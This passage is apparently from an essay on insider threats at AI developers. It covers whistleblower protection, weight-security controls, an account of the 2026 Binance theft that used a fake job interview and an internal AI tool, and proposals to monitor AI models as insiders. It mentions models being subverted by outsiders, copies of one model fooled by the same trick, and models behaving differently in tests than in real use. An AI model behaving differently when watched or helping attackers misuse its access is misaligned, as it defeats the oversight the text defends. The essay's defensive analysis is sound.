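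To a monitoring team, an employee collecting evidence for a regulator looks much like one collecting files for a new employer. The company should tell staff in writing which outside bodies they may contact. When the monitoring team finds what may be a complaint, it should pass the case to someone outside the chain of command, such as a lawyer who answers to independent directors. Otherwise the managers the complaint is about may be the first to learn of it.

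Schneier advised organizations that fear whistleblowers to avoid doing things they wouldn't want to see on a front page. A reader replied that this was naive, since honest companies also need to hide product designs and security flaws. The advice is still good for dealing with employees who object to what the company is doing, but it does nothing about those who want money.

An AI developer can make its model weights extremely hard to copy and still protect whistleblowers, because a person who wants to warn the public needs test results, emails or a memo, and almost never the weights. Equally strict controls on internal documents would silence whistleblowers and probably wouldn't stop a determined thief.

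### When the administrator is a program

AI agents can now do much of the routine work that Alexander hoped to automate, such as reading a fault report, logging in to a server and repairing it. Like other automation, this reduces the number of people who need administrator rights but concentrates those rights in the agent. Anyone who can instruct the agent may be able to use those rights.

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows how that might happen, although the thieves were outsiders. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. The sequence below is based on *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) and *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026).

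1. In June an engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets, the systems that hold customers' money, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced his computer, but the hackers had learned what he and his colleagues did.
2. In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through interviews with a company that did not exist. The coding test he downloaded contained malware.
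3. On October 20 the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
4. On October 29 they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run a malicious script. They emptied five wallets of one currency in four minutes, then moved on to others.

Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the internal AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. The other steps were familiar, including the use of an overly broad permission to deploy software. The published accounts don't explain what the tool could do by itself, so it is unclear whether the hackers needed it. AI agents need the same care as any other powerful automation, but this case gives no reason to treat them as the main danger.

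At Binance, only a limited number of engineers had direct access to the wallets, according to a person quoted by The Straits Times, but the hackers worked out who they were. A two-person rule might also have failed, because the hackers controlled two developers' systems and could perhaps have made a request from one and approved it from the other. Approvals for exporting weights should therefore require the reviewer to touch a physical key and confirm the details on a separate device.

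Binance also had to invent procedures for revoking the hackers' authorizations during the theft. The last unauthorized transfer came almost four hours after the first. A transfer cap would give an AI developer days rather than hours to respond, but the extra time would help little if nobody has practiced cutting off an account, ending its sessions and stopping its agents.

Segal points out that an employee who suspects a job interview infected his laptop has to admit he was job hunting in order to report it. This problem is especially relevant in an industry where people change jobs often. Segal's remedy, which costs almost nothing, is for the company to announce in advance that it won't punish anyone for such a report.

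Some researchers go further and want organizations to treat AI models themselves as insiders. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) points out that models, like people, vary in trustworthiness and that outsiders can subvert them. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) notes that most US insider threat rules refer to a "person" or "personnel" and so may not cover models. It calls on the government to adapt continuous evaluation and monitoring to models that handle sensitive work.

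Some of these measures would work on an AI agent, which can have its own account, temporary rights for one task and logs that it can't alter. Record checks wouldn't, because a model has no debts or travel history, but testers can give it thousands of staged opportunities to misbehave, which they can't do with an engineer. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in such tests won't necessarily do so in real use.

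An agent also shouldn't approve the requests of another copy of the same model. Copies don't differ in habits and weaknesses the way two human administrators do, so a trick that fools one is likely to fool the other. A developer should keep a person as the reviewer for the few actions that could release the weights or turn off the logs, even if agents do nearly all of the other work.
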